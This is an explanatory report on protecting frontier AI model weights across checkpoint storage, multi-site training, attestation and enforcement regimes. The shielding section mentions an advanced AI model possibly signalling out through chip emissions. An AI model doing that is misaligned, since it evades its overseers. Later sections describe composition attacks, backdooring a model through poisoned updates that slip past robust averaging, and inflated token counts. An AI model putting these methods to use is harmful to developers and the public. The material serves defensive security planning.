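Checkpoints need protection from copying and tampering. The foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. But Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so the cluster has to save and reload checkpoints without waiting for a person. A workable rule would allow automatic saving and loading inside the enclave but require two people to approve any copy that leaves it.

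The cluster can detect tampering with a checkpoint by calculating its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signing that hash. Before loading the checkpoint, the cluster calculates the hash again and compares it with the signed one. An intruder who alters the file can't produce a valid signature for the new hash without the key.

A signature can't reveal damage that happened before the checkpoint was saved. Poisoned training data would produce a correctly signed but compromised checkpoint, and so would silent data corruption, in which a defective chip makes arithmetic errors without reporting them. ETSI's specification calls for verifiable records of a model's training history, which could help investigators find the last checkpoint saved before the problem began.

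### People, rooms and parts

Even with the technical barriers in place, some people still have legitimate access. Two-person authorization prevents a bribed employee, or a thief with a stolen password, from exporting the weights alone. The SL5 draft recommends enforcing it with cryptography. One method splits a key so that neither part works without the other.

Suppose ten employees can approve exports and each has an independent 2% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. The chance that at least two are corrupt is

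1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ = 1.6%.

The improvement is smaller if a foreign agency recruits both employees in a pair, or if the second person approves whatever the first asks for. NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the pairs, which makes collusion harder.

Vetting is meant to keep planted or vulnerable employees out of these roles. Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate work to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and the company also interviews staff at the top two levels and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

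A private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, so a foreign agent with a carefully prepared history might pass its screening. The draft leaves open whether SL5 is possible without government help, whether enough monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois law, and how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard.

The rooms are shielded because computers give off faint electromagnetic signals and their power use varies with the work they do. A spy with the right equipment can measure these from outside the room and learn something about the data without logging in. Red Zones therefore need radio shielding and filtered power, and staff may not bring in wireless devices. The draft also requires shielded racks inside weight enclaves, with 100 decibels of attenuation between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which lets through one ten-billionth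 of the signal's power.

Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, since the room is already shielded. Their second reason for shielding the racks is that an advanced AI model might be able to send out messages by varying the chips' emissions. For a criminal group, stealing a password is far easier than exploiting emissions. Larkfield can probably do without shielding at its SL3 sites, but at a site that might one day need SL5, it has to decide whether to install shielding before construction begins.

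Supply chain checks look for parts altered before delivery. The draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware, tests for counterfeits, and contracts that pass the security requirements on to subcontractors. Buyers would also test a sample of AI chips to confirm that the chips' security features work.

Sampling can detect a fault that every chip shares, but it often misses a few altered chips. Suppose a delivery of 10,000 chips includes ten that a spy has modified. If Larkfield tests 100, the chance that the sample includes a modified chip is about 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Larkfield would have to test about 2,600 chips to raise that chance to 95%, and the test would still have to detect the modification. The draft therefore also calls for chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacturing.

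Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data as another supply that needs checking. New data stays in a separate staging area until automated tools have screened it, and a person reviews at least a sample of whatever the tools flag. They acknowledge that the best current detection methods can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker, but the staging area is still worth having because it keeps unscreened data away from the cluster.

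### Attestation and confidential computing

Larkfield doesn't own the servers at its training cluster, so it has to send its weights to machines that another company controls. Attestation lets it check a chip from a distance before doing so. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into the chip, where the rest of the server can't read it.
2. When the chip starts, it verifies that the manufacturer signed its firmware and records a fingerprint of what it loaded.
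3. Larkfield's key server, a separate machine, sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprints with its secret key.
5. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the fingerprints match approved firmware, and that the random number is the one it just sent. The last check stops an attacker from reusing an old answer.
6. If everything matches, the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only this chip can open.

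Confidential computing protects the weights from then on. In the SL5 design, the chip blocks the host (the server's main processor and operating system) from part of the chip's memory, and only then decrypts the weights there and starts work. It encrypts the results before letting the host read them, and encrypts anything it sends to another chip.

Attestation identifies the software a chip is running but can't show that the software is safe. If Larkfield approves a program with a flaw that leaks weights, a chip running it will still pass the check. Each check also covers only the chip's state at that moment, so the SL5 draft requires continuous checks and logs that reveal tampering.

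According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial chips fall short in three ways:

- On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, so a weakness there can undermine the AI chip. The SL5 draft wants the AI chip to control both itself.
- Chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Data has to be unencrypted while a chip computes with it, and an attacker with access to the hardware might be able to read it at that point.
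- Current chips can't prevent composition attacks, in which an intruder combines permitted operations to do something forbidden. For example, one approved operation might select a small part of the weights and another might return a result to the user. Repeating the pair could extract the whole model piece by piece.

The draft offers two possible defenses against composition attacks. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the chip's firmware verify the order of operations as well as each operation, and it removes the need to trust the main processor. A developer could instead merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these don't leak data, alone or in combination. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the software harder to write. It is still unclear whether either approach can handle full-scale training.

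New hardware features take years because engineers have to include them before a chip's design goes to the factory. Larkfield can't require features that no available chip has, but it can write them into its next purchasing contract. Until then, it should require attestation where the chips support it and rely on locked rooms and escorts against physical attacks.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. It ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the priorities it considered, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

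### Prescriptive and outcome-based wording

A prescriptive requirement specifies what the operator must do, such as installing a vestibule at every entrance. An outcome-based requirement specifies a result, such as preventing theft of the weights, and lets the operator choose the method. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a draft guide to managing AI security risks, is outcome-based. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the profile offers references for an organization to consider but no specific instructions for reaching its recommended outcomes.

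Flexible wording has advantages. AI chips differ so much that a rule written around an Nvidia feature might make no sense for Google's chips, and a detailed rule can become outdated before a building opens. Wiley Rein encouraged companies to use the comment period on SP 800-239 to ask NIST for enough flexibility.

Each style gives a weak site a different way to pass. The table shows several versions of a requirement for Larkfield's checkpoint storage.

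| Wording | How a weak site could pass |
|---|---|
| "The site prevents theft of checkpoints." | It knows of no thefts and says its firewall is adequate. |
| "Two people approve every checkpoint export." | It installs an approval tool, but an administrator can still copy the files through the backup system. |
| "Two people approve the actions that the site has listed." | It lists deleting files but not copying them. |
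| "No one person can copy a checkpoint out of storage by any route, including backups and management tools. Two key holders approve every export." | It misses a route that nobody has tested, or both key holders collude. |

The third version resembles the NIST catalogue's control on two-person authorization, AC-3(2), which leaves the list of actions blank. The SL5 draft says the list should emphasize operations involving protected models and their keys, but doesn't fill it in. For a shared floor, Larkfield should write its own list and include copying, exporting and decrypting weights.

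The last version specifies both a result and a method. Because it specifies the result, an operator can't comply by following the method while ignoring an obvious way around it. The method gives an assessor something specific to look for. An operator may have a better method, so Larkfield could accept an alternative if the operator shows that it stops the same attack. Larkfield, not the operator, should decide whether it does.

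A requirement's scope can create a bigger loophole than its wording. Developers themselves decide which of their models need SL5 protection. In RAND's framework for research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the protection likely to be needed against each class of attacker, but they also let organizations decide which secrets deserve it. NIST goes further and lets organizations use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions in its AI overlays as they like.

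That freedom suits a company planning its own security, but in a common minimum standard it would let a developer avoid the strictest requirements by deciding that none of its models qualifies. The document that sets out the controls therefore also has to define which models and sites they cover, using criteria that someone outside the company can check.

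## Training one model across several sites

Larkfield's inventory lists only one training cluster. If its next model needs two or more, the clusters will have to exchange data throughout the run, and a thief could attack the connection as well as the buildings. An intruder at one site could also use the connection to damage the model at every site.

### Why developers spread training out

The main reason Guo and Tomlinson give for training across several data centers is that a single one eventually runs short of space, power or cooling. Their example is Microsoft, which has connected data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber-optic cables and calls the network an AI Wide Area Network. Because no other traffic congests the cables, the sites can work on one model in nearly real time.

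Developers rarely publish where they trained a model, so there are few confirmed cases of training across several sites. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes synchronized training across several data centers. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes how Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can roughly provide.

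Spreading training out also limits the damage from hardware failures. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. Conventional training, in which every chip waits for the others, did useful work only 27% of the time. That rose to 58% when the system could drop failed machines and continue, and to 88% when eight groups of chips trained separately and merged their results.

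The same team let a training run use spare machines in other locations. A run that started with four groups of machines and sometimes had 16 finished in 62% of the usual time. But each group needs its own copy of the model, so a developer that borrows a distant cluster overnight adds a site with full weights and has to make sure no copy remains there in the morning. The newsletter Data Center Richness predicts that such capacity will supplement the largest clusters but not replace them.

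### What crosses the link

In conventional training, each site works through a different batch of data and calculates a gradient, a list of small changes, one for each weight. The sites average their gradients and apply the result before starting the next step.

Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) in 2023. Each site takes many training steps by itself and then shares only the total change in its weights. The 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, cuts the model into 24 fragments. At every step, each site sends one fragment to a central program called the syncer, which merges the sites' versions and sends back the result.

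The table shows the amounts for a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes.

| What a site sends | How often | Amount | What someone who could read it would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, in conventional training | Every step | 2 TB | Help in updating an older stolen checkpoint |
| Total changes, in the original DiLoCo | About every 500 steps | 2 TB | The same |
| Fragments of the weights, in Decoupled DiLoCo | One fragment every step | About 83 GB | The whole model after 24 steps |
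| A full copy, for a site that joins or recovers | Occasionally | 2 TB or more | The whole model at once |

If a step takes ten seconds, conventional training needs a link of about 1,600 gigabits per second.

Larkfield's inventory needs to include the syncer because it holds the complete weights. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, so a list of buildings with AI chips could omit it. It has one part for each group of chips, and Larkfield could place each part beside its group so that only changes to the weights cross the long link.

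Guo and Tomlinson warn that connecting data centers exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic or mount a man-in-the-middle attack, secretly relaying and perhaps altering the data. Dedicated fiber carries no other customers' traffic, but a cable between Wisconsin and Atlanta still runs for hundreds of miles outside any secured perimeter. Guo and Tomlinson's draft recommends general measures, such as continuously checking every user and device, but none specific to these links.

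### The SL5 draft's rules for several sites

Thiergart and colleagues address the problem more directly. Their draft standard has five rules that affect training across sites:

- Every facility on the developer's private network, including a remote office, meets all the SL5 requirements.
- Each weight enclave stays inside one building.
- No network may connect two enclaves directly.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Any transfer too big for that limit travels on encrypted physical media, such as a drive.
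- Other traffic between facilities passes through two encryptors in a row, made by different suppliers.

The first rule is itself a security floor, since it doesn't let a small office have weaker protection just because it is small. The next three make it hard to train one model in two places. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules, or may need very different methods from today's.

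### How an outbound bandwidth cap works

An outbound bandwidth cap works because model weights are large. An intruder who has defeated every other protection still has to send terabytes through the capped connection, which gives the defenders time to notice.

| Outbound speed | Time to send 2 TB | Time to send 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 0.84 gigabits per second | 5.3 hours | 1.3 hours |
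| 5 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |

The last column matters because a thief can compress the weights before sending them. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 loses some quality but makes the file a quarter of the size. Larkfield should therefore base its cap on the smallest copy worth stealing. If that copy has S bytes and Larkfield wants a theft to take at least D seconds, the cap is S/D bytes per second. For 0.5 terabytes and 30 days, the cap is about 190 kilobytes per second.

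A cap of 190 kilobytes per second still allows about 48,000 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes of text per token, so an enclave can answer many questions under a cap that makes theft slow. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or by combining results before they leave the enclave. They also warn that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the output that must cross the boundary. A company with a small model and millions of users would need another protection.

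The cap limits how fast data can leave, but not the total amount. A thief who goes unnoticed for 30 days still gets the compressed model, and could take it in small portions over several months. The draft therefore also calls for a running count of outgoing data, monitoring for hidden messages, and tests that try to get data out, though it lets each organization decide how often to run those tests.

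The conflict with training follows from a short calculation. Suppose each site has to send an update every T seconds, and the update is a fraction f of the model's size S. The link then needs a speed of at least

b = fS/T.

At that speed, a thief who can use the link needs S/b seconds to take the model, which is

S ÷ (fS/T) = T/f.

If the sites exchange updates a quarter of the model's size every hour, the link between them is fast enough for a thief to copy the whole model in four hours. This holds for a model of any size, because the updates grow in proportion to the model. To make theft take 23 days, the sites would have to wait 5.8 days between updates, and a thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could still steal them in 5.8 days.

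### How far low-communication training helps

DiLoCo makes T longer, and compression makes f smaller. In the Google experiments that Douillard reports, combining them cut the bandwidth needed for a simulated run across eight data centers by more than 99%, from 198 gigabits per second with conventional training to 0.84. In separate tests on real models, average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

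Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights were similar in quality to conventionally trained ones. Their 2-billion-weight model scored slightly lower than the conventional version on text after a short training run (54.4 against 55.1) and slightly higher after one 50 times longer (64.9 against 64.5). Quality was slightly lower with 16 groups than with eight. A 2-terabyte model would be more than 80 times larger than the 12-billion-weight one that Google trained across four regions, so it is uncertain how well these results apply to frontier models.

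Compression seems to have a limit. Using 4 bits for each value in an update instead of 16 raised the model's error on new text by only 0.09%, but using 2 bits raised it by 32%, and 1 bit by 83%. The researchers called the 2-bit and 1-bit results unacceptable. Unless someone finds a better method, f can't go much below a quarter.

These savings make training across distant sites practical, but it still needs far more bandwidth than a cap that stops theft would allow. Google's 12-billion-weight model takes up about 24 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. At 2 gigabits per second, the slowest connection speed Douillard gives, a thief could copy out the whole model in 96 seconds. Under Larkfield's example cap of 1 megabyte per second, sending a compressed update for a 2-terabyte model would take 5.8 days. In that time, at ten seconds a step, each site would take about 50,000 steps, 100 times as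 many as the original DiLoCo experiments took between merges. The copies would probably drift too far apart for merging to work well.

Newer versions mostly reduce the time sites spend waiting for transfers rather than the amount of data they send. In *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), each site alternates between two versions of the model, training one while the update from the other is in transit. Earlier methods that avoided waiting applied updates late or let the copies drift apart. LACCO avoids both problems, and in the paper's own tests it had the lowest error of the methods that keep training during transfers. But it sends as much data as DiLoCo, and the tests went only up to half a billion weights and 16 groups.

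*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all copies of the model match exactly after each exchange. This helps when connections fail, and the results ranged from comparable to DiLoCo's to nearly identical to them. But if no exchange brings every site back to the same weights, Larkfield can't detect tampering simply by checking that all the copies match.

### Carrying drives and splitting the model

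Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could stay within the rules by exchanging updates once a day on encrypted drives. Delivering a 2-terabyte drive daily transfers as much data as a steady connection of 23 megabytes per second. That rate is well above the cap, but a thief can't exploit the deliveries remotely.

Their example is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Shipping weights on drives works better for this than for earlier stages of training. Each site can spend the day generating attempts with the previous day's weights. The attempts are text, which may fit under the cap, while the new weights arrive by courier. For ordinary pretraining, a day between exchanges means 8,640 ten-second steps, about 17 times the interval in the original DiLoCo experiments. An approach like LACCO's might let the clusters keep working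 while the drives are in transit, but nobody appears to have tried that at this scale.

Shipping drives also creates many copies of the weights. If three outlying sites each send a drive to the main one every day and get one back, a 90-day run involves 540 trips. A lost drive doesn't expose the weights if the encryption holds and the key travels separately, but Larkfield would have to track every drive and destroy or erase it afterwards.

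Another approach is to divide the model so that no site holds all of it. One site could keep the first half of the layers (the stages data passes through) and another site the second half. A thief would then have to steal from both sites to get the whole model. If each site had an independent 5% chance of a theft, the chance of losing both halves would be 0.25%. A single administrator with access to both sites would undo most of that benefit.

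Splitting a model this way increases the traffic. The first site sends its intermediate results for every token to the second, which sends corrections back. Suppose a training step covers 16 million tokens and takes ten seconds, and the model passes along 16,000 two-byte numbers for each token. Each step then moves 512 gigabytes in each direction, or about 410 gigabits per second. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) cites several methods for splitting models over slow connections, including Subspace Networks and Swarm Parallelism. But even if such a method cut the traffic a hundredfold, the link would still need to be about 500 times as fast as a cap of 1 megabyte per second allows.

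A model split between sites during training also has to stay split afterwards. If Larkfield joins the halves at its serving site, a thief can wait and steal the whole model there.

### A fast link between equally secure sites

Larkfield could also exempt the link between its training clusters from the cap and keep the cap on every other exit. This is probably the most practical choice below SL5. The private link doesn't lead to the internet, so a thief inside either building would still have to get the weights out through a capped exit or tap the cable and break its encryption.

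The exemption makes the two clusters a single enclave. An intruder at the less secure site can reach the weights at the other, so both sites have to meet the higher security level, and a site that fails has to be disconnected. Larkfield would also need to check that no machine on the link has a second, uncapped route out. Such a route is most likely to be on the management network described earlier.

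At SL5, the choice depends on whether long-distance encryption can withstand a leading intelligence agency. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, even with several approved encryptors in a row. If the encryption is strong enough, they might be able to relax the ban on connecting enclaves. Otherwise, training at SL5 may have to stay in one building or rely on drives.

### Encryption and the December 2026 announcement

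The two encryptors on a link each add a layer of encryption, so the traffic should stay private if one fails. The draft requires both to meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption equipment. The preferred devices are the more secure ones available to government agencies and their contractors, if the government cooperates. Any cable carrying enclave traffic out of a protected area also needs a guarded or tamper-resistant route, even if the traffic is encrypted.

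Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

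Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses affect a particular link between training sites. Two encryptors typically use a public-key method to agree on a secret key, then use that key with a faster method to encrypt the data. The recommended remedy is to move to post-quantum standards, which replace public-key methods, and this suggests that the weaknesses lie in those methods. But the statement doesn't say so, or whether an attacker could use the weaknesses to read traffic, forge signatures or both.

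If the weaknesses do affect how Larkfield's encryptors agree on keys, traffic recorded earlier could become readable. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*. A spy would only have to record one transfer of a full checkpoint, not a whole training run.

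Replacing the encryptors protects only what Larkfield sends afterwards. The old recordings lose value because a model that leads the field today may be ordinary in a year, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would still be dangerous after better ones appeared. Larkfield should therefore find out which links have carried full weights, which algorithms they used and when, and assume that someone may eventually read that traffic.

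A second supplier wouldn't help against this kind of weakness. Thiergart and colleagues require two suppliers to protect against mistakes in one company's firmware, hardware, key management or handling of network protocols. If both products correctly use the same broken algorithm, an attacker can open both layers in the same way. Suppose each product has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw of its own, and the shared algorithm has a 3% chance of being broken. The chance that both layers fail is

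0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05² = 3.2%.

If the two layers use unrelated algorithms that each carry the same 3% risk, each layer has a 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or 7.9%, chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is only 0.6%. The percentages are invented, but they show that a shared algorithm can cancel most of the benefit of buying from two companies. The FIPS requirement makes a shared algorithm more likely because it limits both suppliers to the same list of approved algorithms.

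Larkfield's contract should therefore require different algorithms as well as different suppliers. In Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan recommends hybrid schemes, which combine several systems. Research that Anthropic published on November 30 strengthens the case for such schemes. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the company found a new method that weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method doesn't break them in practice, but Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in them over the long run. The company says the weaknesses announced on December 5 are unrelated to this research. Moving to the new standards is still sensible, but using one of them for both layers would recreate the original problem.

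Officials stressed that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength. Larkfield can usually update an encryptor's software or swap the device, but the chips in its clusters are harder to change. The built-in hardware that verifies firmware, which the NSA singled out, may use cryptography that can't be updated after installation. The same kind of hardware supports attestation, so if an attacker could forge its signatures, a fake chip might pass as genuine and receive the key to the weights.

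Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant algorithms in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They had expected the move to take several years. New equipment for US national security systems must use these algorithms from January 1, 2027. That rule doesn't bind an ordinary AI developer, but Larkfield could apply it to new chips and encryptors, and move the link between its clusters before its office systems. Encrypted drives are a stopgap, because staff can deliver the keys by hand and avoid the public-key step.

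### Corrupted updates from one site

Even if the links between sites are encrypted, an intruder who controls one cluster can send harmful changes through them, and the merge will pass those changes on to every other copy of the model.

A plain average of the sites' updates gives no protection against an intruder who controls one site. Suppose seven honest sites each send an update of +1 for a particular weight, and the intruder, at an eighth site, wants to lower it by 1. The intruder sends −15, and the average becomes (7 − 15)/8 = −1. With more honest sites, the intruder can send a more negative number.

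Robust averaging merges contributions by a rule that limits how far any one of them can move the result. The syncer could take the median for each weight, which in this example would be +1, or discard outliers. Such rules stop crude attacks and many accidents. But honest sites train on different data and never agree exactly, so an intruder can make small changes that stay within the normal variation. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) demonstrated this on small image recognition models. Its attacks got past several robust rules and planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a chosen signal, without lowering the models' accuracy.

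The DiLoCo results suggest that outliers would be especially hard to spot when training a large language model. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the updates from different groups pointed in almost unrelated directions. If all the updates have length R and are at right angles to each other, any two are R√2 apart. A harmful update of the same length, also at right angles to the rest, is R√2 from each of them too, so a filter based on distance can't separate it from the legitimate updates.

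Their own merging rule averages the lengths and the directions of the updates separately. They chose it to keep training stable, but it also prevents a site from taking over the direction by sending a huge update. The intruder could still exaggerate the length, so Larkfield would need to cap that too. Even then, the intruder could push the model slightly in the same direction every round, and the changes would add up.

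Two other features of Decoupled DiLoCo suit sites that are slow or broken better than hostile ones. The syncer gives each site a weight of

(tokens processed)² ÷ (steps taken),

using numbers that the site itself reports. Among eight equal sites, each normally has 12.5% of the total weight. If one falsely doubles its token count, its share rises to 4/11, or 36%. If it claims ten times as many tokens, its share is 93%. The syncer should therefore count the work independently or cap each site's share.

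The syncer can also go ahead when only one site has reported. This lets training continue through failures, but an intruder who delayed the other sites' traffic could become the only contributor to a merge. Waiting for all eight sites would prevent that, but in a test with chips of different speeds, waiting for all participants reduced useful time from 100% to 84%. Larkfield might reasonably require five of the eight sites to report before a merge.

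Checking the work directly may be more effective than a clever average. The syncer can record the order of events precisely enough to reproduce a run bit for bit. Larkfield could use that record to repeat a random sample of one site's rounds at a trusted site and compare the results. If it repeated 2% of the rounds and an intruder had to corrupt 100 of them to achieve anything, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Both sites would need the same type of chip, because different chips can round numbers differently.

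Repeating the work at the trusted site wouldn't reveal poisoned training data, because that site would process the same data and get the same result. Larkfield therefore needs to sign the data after screening it, so that a site can't substitute its own.

### Open volunteer networks

Some projects train models on computers that volunteers or paid strangers contribute over the internet. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that it trained this way using reinforcement learning. Its system sent the current weights to contributors, who used them to generate attempts at tasks. The system then checked the attempts before training the model on them. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* is also partly for groups of independent collaborators with slow, consumer-grade connections.

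A minimum security standard can't keep the weights secret in such a network. With DiLoCo and similar methods, each participant that trains the model has a full copy. The organizer may not know who the participants are, and can't inspect their homes or offices or make them delete anything. Prime Intellect published its weights, so it didn't need to keep them secret. For an open model, the remaining security problem is tampering, so the checks on corrupted updates matter more than locks or bandwidth caps.

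Splitting the model among volunteers would keep any one of them from holding all of it, but one person can join under many names. Suppose the organizer divides a model into 20 parts and gives each newcomer one at random. Someone who wanted every part would need about 72 identities on average, which a criminal group or a state could easily create. They would also have to collect the parts at about the same time, because training keeps changing the weights.

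The simplest rule for a developer with a dangerous model is never to train it on a network that accepts unidentified participants. This rule doesn't stop a project that chooses to build such a model on an open network. These projects are still much smaller than frontier training runs, but the methods that let Google train across four regions on ordinary connections also make larger volunteer runs easier. Because the participants may be anonymous and in dozens of countries, there may be no operator to sign a contract or answer to a regulator.

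## Making the floor binding

Larkfield's eight sites involve a cloud company, a storage company, a landlord, a repair contractor and a data supplier, and none of them has to follow a document Larkfield wrote. They will follow it if they would otherwise lose something they value, such as a customer, a government contract, a supply of chips or permission to operate. Six instruments can impose such a loss.

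| Instrument | Whom it reaches | Sites that escape | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Operators and suppliers that sign | The developer's own sites; subcontractors without the same terms | Damages, termination, removal of the weights |
| Industry certification | Companies that join | Sites of companies that stay out | Loss of the certificate, bad publicity |
| Government purchasing rule | Companies that want to sell to the government | Sites that play no part in the government's service | Loss of government business |
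| Export license | Foreign buyers of controlled chips | Sites in the exporting country; sites using other chips | No more chips, fines, prosecution |
| Statute | Companies that meet the law's definition | Sites holding only models below its threshold | Fines, orders to stop work |
| Agreement between states | Member governments and, through them, companies | Sites in other countries; secret sites | Loss of chip imports or other sanctions |

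Larkfield can write a contract without waiting for anyone else to act. The other five instruments depend on competitors or governments.

### Contracts with operators

Larkfield attaches the floor to its contract with the cloud company, which promises to impose the same terms on anyone it hires, such as the repair depot. The contract also needs to give Larkfield the right to inspect, set a deadline for reporting incidents, and allow Larkfield to remove the weights at once if a site falls below the floor.

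A contract can also raise an operator's stake in preventing theft. In the earlier illustration of Varian's model, a hosting company with $5 at stake for every dollar that a unit of effort costs stopped improving its security when the chance of failure reached 20%. If the contract made it pay another $15 after a theft, it would have $20 at stake and would keep improving until the chance fell to 1/20, or 5%. Matching the developer's 1% would take a payment of $95. Cloud companies commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees, so damages alone are unlikely to be enough. Larkfield might also take years to discover a theft and might never trace it to one site. It should therefore charge the operator for missing a requirement, which an inspector can see, as well as for losing the weights.

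The US Defense Department has used contracts this way on a large scale, with a standard clause that requires contractors to protect sensitive defense information on their own computers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), reports that when the department let contractors vouch for themselves, auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place. The failings included missing multifactor authentication and poor handling of known software flaws. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment before it awards them a contract.

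Larkfield can't use a contract to enforce the floor at its own research office, where the forgotten checkpoint was, because there is no outside operator to sue or replace. An insurer or investor could demand that the office meet the floor too, and a recognized standard would help them do so. IAPS expects a standard for AI data centers to let companies prove the quality of their security to investors, insurers and customers.

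### Certification by the industry

If every developer wrote the same terms into its contracts, operators would face something close to an industry rule. The payment card industry has a security standard with 12 main requirements, and a shop that wants to take cards has little choice but to accept them. The card networks can insist on the standard because every shop needs them, and AI developers have no equivalent. The largest cloud companies and chip makers might have enough power, but the cloud companies would be setting rules for their own buildings.

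Without that power, membership is voluntary. The US electricity industry tried voluntary membership for a similar weakest-link problem, in which one utility's poor reliability can destabilize the whole grid. After a power failure in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, the industry created the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC set standards but had no legal power to enforce them, and some companies didn't fully follow them. NERC eventually asked for that power, and Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

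A certificate is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. Mitch and colleagues cite a test of the scanning tools used to assess compliance with the payment card standard. Some tools did not consistently detect known weaknesses, so businesses with serious flaws received certificates.

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that includes safety assessments by internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) explains that the accord is voluntary. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire the external auditors. An auditor hired to judge how a model behaves may have no reason to visit the building where its checkpoints are stored, so the accord will help with weight security only if the auditors' instructions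 include it.

### Government purchasing rules

A government can refuse to buy from companies that don't meet its floor. FedRAMP already does this for cloud services, and it can suspend or withdraw a provider's authorization. Mitch and colleagues sketch a three-tier extension for AI developers. Models that handle personnel or financial records would need protection equivalent to SL1 to SL3, those used with law enforcement or critical infrastructure data would need SL4, and those used with secret intelligence would need SL5.

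Federal agencies can use several frontier models through government-approved cloud services, but the developers don't have to apply the full set of controls to the sites where they build those models. If Larkfield sold to the government this way, the approved service would have to be secure, but the training cluster, checkpoint storage and research office could hold the same weights with weaker protection. A purchasing rule would close this gap if it required developers to meet the floor at every site from which someone could steal a model that the government uses.

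Strict rules can drive away suppliers. Startups with fewer than 50 employees describe US defense security requirements as a serious barrier, and some avoid defense work. Slow approvals can also lead buyers to bypass the rules. When FedRAMP fell behind in approving new services, some agencies used unapproved ones.

### Lessons from other regulated industries

The RAND study compares security rules for chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, defense suppliers, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. It counts these as seven regimes, although its list has eight. They differ in who runs them and how strict they are, but Mitch and colleagues found four elements in all of them:

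- leadership and institutional capacity, meaning a body with the authority, expertise and staff to run the regime;
- security requirements that tell companies what to protect and how well;
- compliance verification, such as audits, inspections and automated scans;
- enforcement through penalties, loss of benefits or public disclosure.

When one element was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps in their security.

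This happened with the rules for health records under HIPAA, a law that covers more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organizations. In its early years, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on the organizations' own assessments and rarely audited one unless someone had complained or reported a breach. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Smaller providers struggled even to complete the required risk assessment because they had no security experts.

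The department's number of investigators then fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to just 60 at one point, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. If each of those 60 had visited one organization a week for 50 weeks a year, they would have needed more than 300 years to visit all one million. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that the audits were also too narrow to properly assess how well organizations protected electronic records.

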